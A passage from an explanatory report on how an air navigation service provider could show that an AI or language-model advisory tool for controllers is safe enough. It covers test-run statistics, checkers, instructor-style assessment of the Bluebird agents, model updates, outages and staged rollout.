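| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

The provider has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it keeps testing until the result looks good enough, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer applies. If the developer changes the prompt after a failure, the count returns to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

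At one minute per run, 1,000 computers could complete three million runs in about two days. The same test would occupy 100 controllers for a year at 20 conflicts an hour, which is impractical. Trials with people therefore can't show that the advice is almost never wrong, but they can measure how often controllers catch wrong advice.

### Why simulated runs count for less

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same traffic the tool will meet. Suppose a developer creates 1,000 encounters and runs 3,000 variants of each, with small changes in speed and position. Variants of the same encounter tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than separate encounters would. A common estimate of the effective number of runs is

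n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants per encounter and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.1, the three million runs are worth about 10,000 independent ones. A clean result then supports a failure rate of about one in 3,300, far from one in a million.

More varied encounters reduce this problem, but they don't make up for what the simulator leaves out. Suppose one real conflict in 100,000 involves a clearance that the controller hasn't entered yet. If the simulator records every clearance immediately, three million runs will contain no such conflict, and the provider can't tell from a perfect score how the tool would handle one.

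When the provider knows how common each kind of conflict is, it can test each kind separately and weight the results by frequency. If storms affect 1 per cent of conflicts and the tool fails in 2 per cent of those, these failures alone amount to one in every 5,000 conflicts. But both the frequencies and the list of things that can go wrong have to come from real traffic.

### What a checker or a narrower task changes

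A separate checker appears to greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. If the language model makes an unsafe proposal at most once in 1,000 conflicts, and the checker misses at most one unsafe proposal in 1,000, unsafe advice reaches the controller at most once in a million conflicts. The model's figure would be supported by 3,000 conflicts with no unsafe proposals, and the checker's by 3,000 deliberately unsafe proposals with no misses. Being 95 per cent confident in both figures together would take about 3,700 of each.

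This method reduces the number of runs only if the artificial proposals are as hard to catch as the model's real mistakes. Testing the checker on real mistakes alone would require 3,000 of them, which again takes three million runs at one mistake per 1,000 conflicts. Multiplying the model's error rate by the checker's miss rate is also invalid when both rely on the same wrong data, such as a record with a missing clearance. The checker is still worth having because engineers can verify its code.

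EASA (2026) takes a similar view of AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output, but it does need it if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output. This principle doesn't directly cover advice to controllers, but it supports devoting most of the evidence to showing that the check works.

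Some, but not all, restrictions on the tool's use also lower the target. If the centre uses the tool in only one of its 20 sectors and still allows two wrong pieces a year, the target falls to about one in 58,000, which would take 175,000 runs without an error to demonstrate. But flights through that sector would face 20 times the risk, so the authority might reasonably refuse.

Limiting the harm the model can do is better, for example by letting it choose only from a solver's list of safe resolutions. The provider might then accept one poor choice in 1,000 conflicts, and showing that the model meets this target would take 3,000 test runs without a poor choice. The solver and checker would then have to meet the stricter target.

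These targets don't count the conflicts a tool would prevent, and supporters of AI in aviation can fairly object to that. Proposed Issue 03 partly addresses this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for software assurance one level less strict, except where a failure could be catastrophic. But losses of separation are rare, so proving the benefit in live traffic could take years.

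### Testing agents like trainee controllers

Counting losses of separation can also miss unsafe controlling. In tests that Project Bluebird presented in January 2026, Carvell and colleagues had instructors assess two AI agents, the rule-based Hawk and the optimisation-based Falcon, much as they assess trainee controllers. Neither agent is a language model. No controller worked with the agents, and the humans in what the team calls "human-in-the-loop" testing were the assessors.

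The framework comes from the five-month basic course that NATS gives new area controllers, which is shaped by the British regulator's requirements. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors decided which of the course's objectives to apply to software. They kept most of the objectives for safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but left out radio communication and human factors.

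Each agent controlled a fictional sector called Medway in three half-hour exercises. The agent's developers had about 30 practice exercises but could not see the test exercises. An instructor watched each run, graded each competency on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons for each grade. A certified assessor then read all the reports and gave the final grades. An agent had to be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

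| Agent and date | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | coordination | safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | none | all four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | controlling, planning, coordination | safety |

Falcon failed on safety even though its aircraft never lost separation. Instructors expect a controller to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that stay safe even if a pilot responds late or the controller cannot give further instructions. In the crossing example, slowing B by 20 kt leaves 5.5 NM, but a small change in the wind could use up the extra half mile, so separation would hold only by luck. Andriuškevičius and Sun scored only the outcome, so their trial could not detect such faults. The assessor's comments on Hawk mention one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, although its aircraft also stayed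 apart.

Hawk improved after its developers changed it, in response to the written comments, to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft sooner. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three test exercises. If Hawk was tested on the same three in August, some of the improvement may not carry over to other exercises.

At least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees, to test whether the instructors agreed with each other. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, which is well above chance but below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement. The instructors graded agents as consistently as they graded trainees.

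The team also replayed trainees' clearances to check its simulator. Horizontal errors averaged 0.17 to 0.26 NM, but they were measured against the training college's simulator, not real flights.

A language model could take the same test, because the framework accepts any agent that can use the simulator's interface. A pass would show that it can handle basic exercises to an instructor's satisfaction, but not that it is ready for live traffic, since trainees who pass still have to complete further courses and supervised work. Ninety minutes of traffic is also far too little to reveal a rare failure. A language model may answer differently when the wording changes, so an examiner cannot assume, as with a trainee, that a model that resolves one crossing correctly will handle a similar one. Finally, both agents controlled the traffic themselves, so a pass would not show how a controller would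 respond to the same agent's advice.

### Updates, hosting and outages

Approval applies to a particular version of the software. If an outside company hosts the language model and replaces it with a newer one, the provider's functional system has changed, even if the provider didn't plan it. EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. A contract should therefore let the provider stay on a named version and require notice before the company withdraws it. Even then, the company could withdraw the version before the authority approves it, for example if testing and review take 18 months and the company supports each version for only 12.

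A new version of the model doesn't always require redoing the whole safety case. If the case relies mainly on the checker, the provider can run stored conflicts through both versions and examine every one where the advice differs. But even 3,000 conflicts without a failure can't confirm a target failure rate of one in a million.

Outages create a different hazard because a hosted service can fail in all 20 sectors at once. Even a service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If the air navigation service provider has let each sector accept 15 per cent more flights because controllers have the tool, an outage leaves every controller with more traffic than they can safely handle without it. Flow managers can't quickly remove aircraft already in the air. Until the provider has tested this situation, it should set sector capacity as if the tool were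 off.

Running the model on the provider's own computers avoids unplanned updates and dependence on an outside connection. It also keeps live traffic data, which may cover military airspace, inside the centre. The provider then has to maintain the hardware, install security fixes and test whether those fixes change the advice.

### From replay to limited advice

A provider can start with offline replay, in which the tool processes recorded radio calls and traffic from its intended sector and no controller on duty sees its advice. The provider should move past this stage only if the tool passes the fault tests in the earlier sections and gives no unsafe advice in 3,000 conflicts that its developers have never used. Instructors should also examine 300 of these pieces of advice and find that all of them ensure separation.

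In shadow use, the tool receives live data, but its advice goes only to a log. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 allows such "shadow operations" to gather service experience. At this stage the tool encounters real data gaps, late entries and outages. Controllers resolve the conflicts their own way, so evaluators must still simulate what the advice would have done. To leave this stage, the tool must give 30,000 pieces of advice with none unsafe, which supports a rate of unsafe advice below one in 10,000. A busy sector could produce that many in about three months, but the trial should last a year to cover each season's weather. The 30-controller simulation of planted errors must also succeed before any controller sees live advice.

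Limited advice should begin in one sector during quiet hours, only for level aircraft, with normal staffing and no increase in capacity. If one piece of advice in 10,000 is unsafe and controllers catch nine out of ten unsafe pieces, one piece in 100,000 becomes a wrong clearance, or about one a year at 320 pieces a day. Shadow use can't rule out that rate, so the authority should allow live advice only if shadow use and separate evidence for the checker together show that the system meets the safety target. The provider can then extend the hours, the traffic or the number of sectors, one at a time and with new evidence for each. If unsafe advice appears on the display even once, the provider should switch the advice off until it has found the cause and the authority has accepted the correction.

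Regulation 2017/373 requires the notification, the safety assessment and the monitoring. Bluebird's results support the review by instructors, though they come from agents that are not language models. The order of the stages and the numbers attached to them are inferences.
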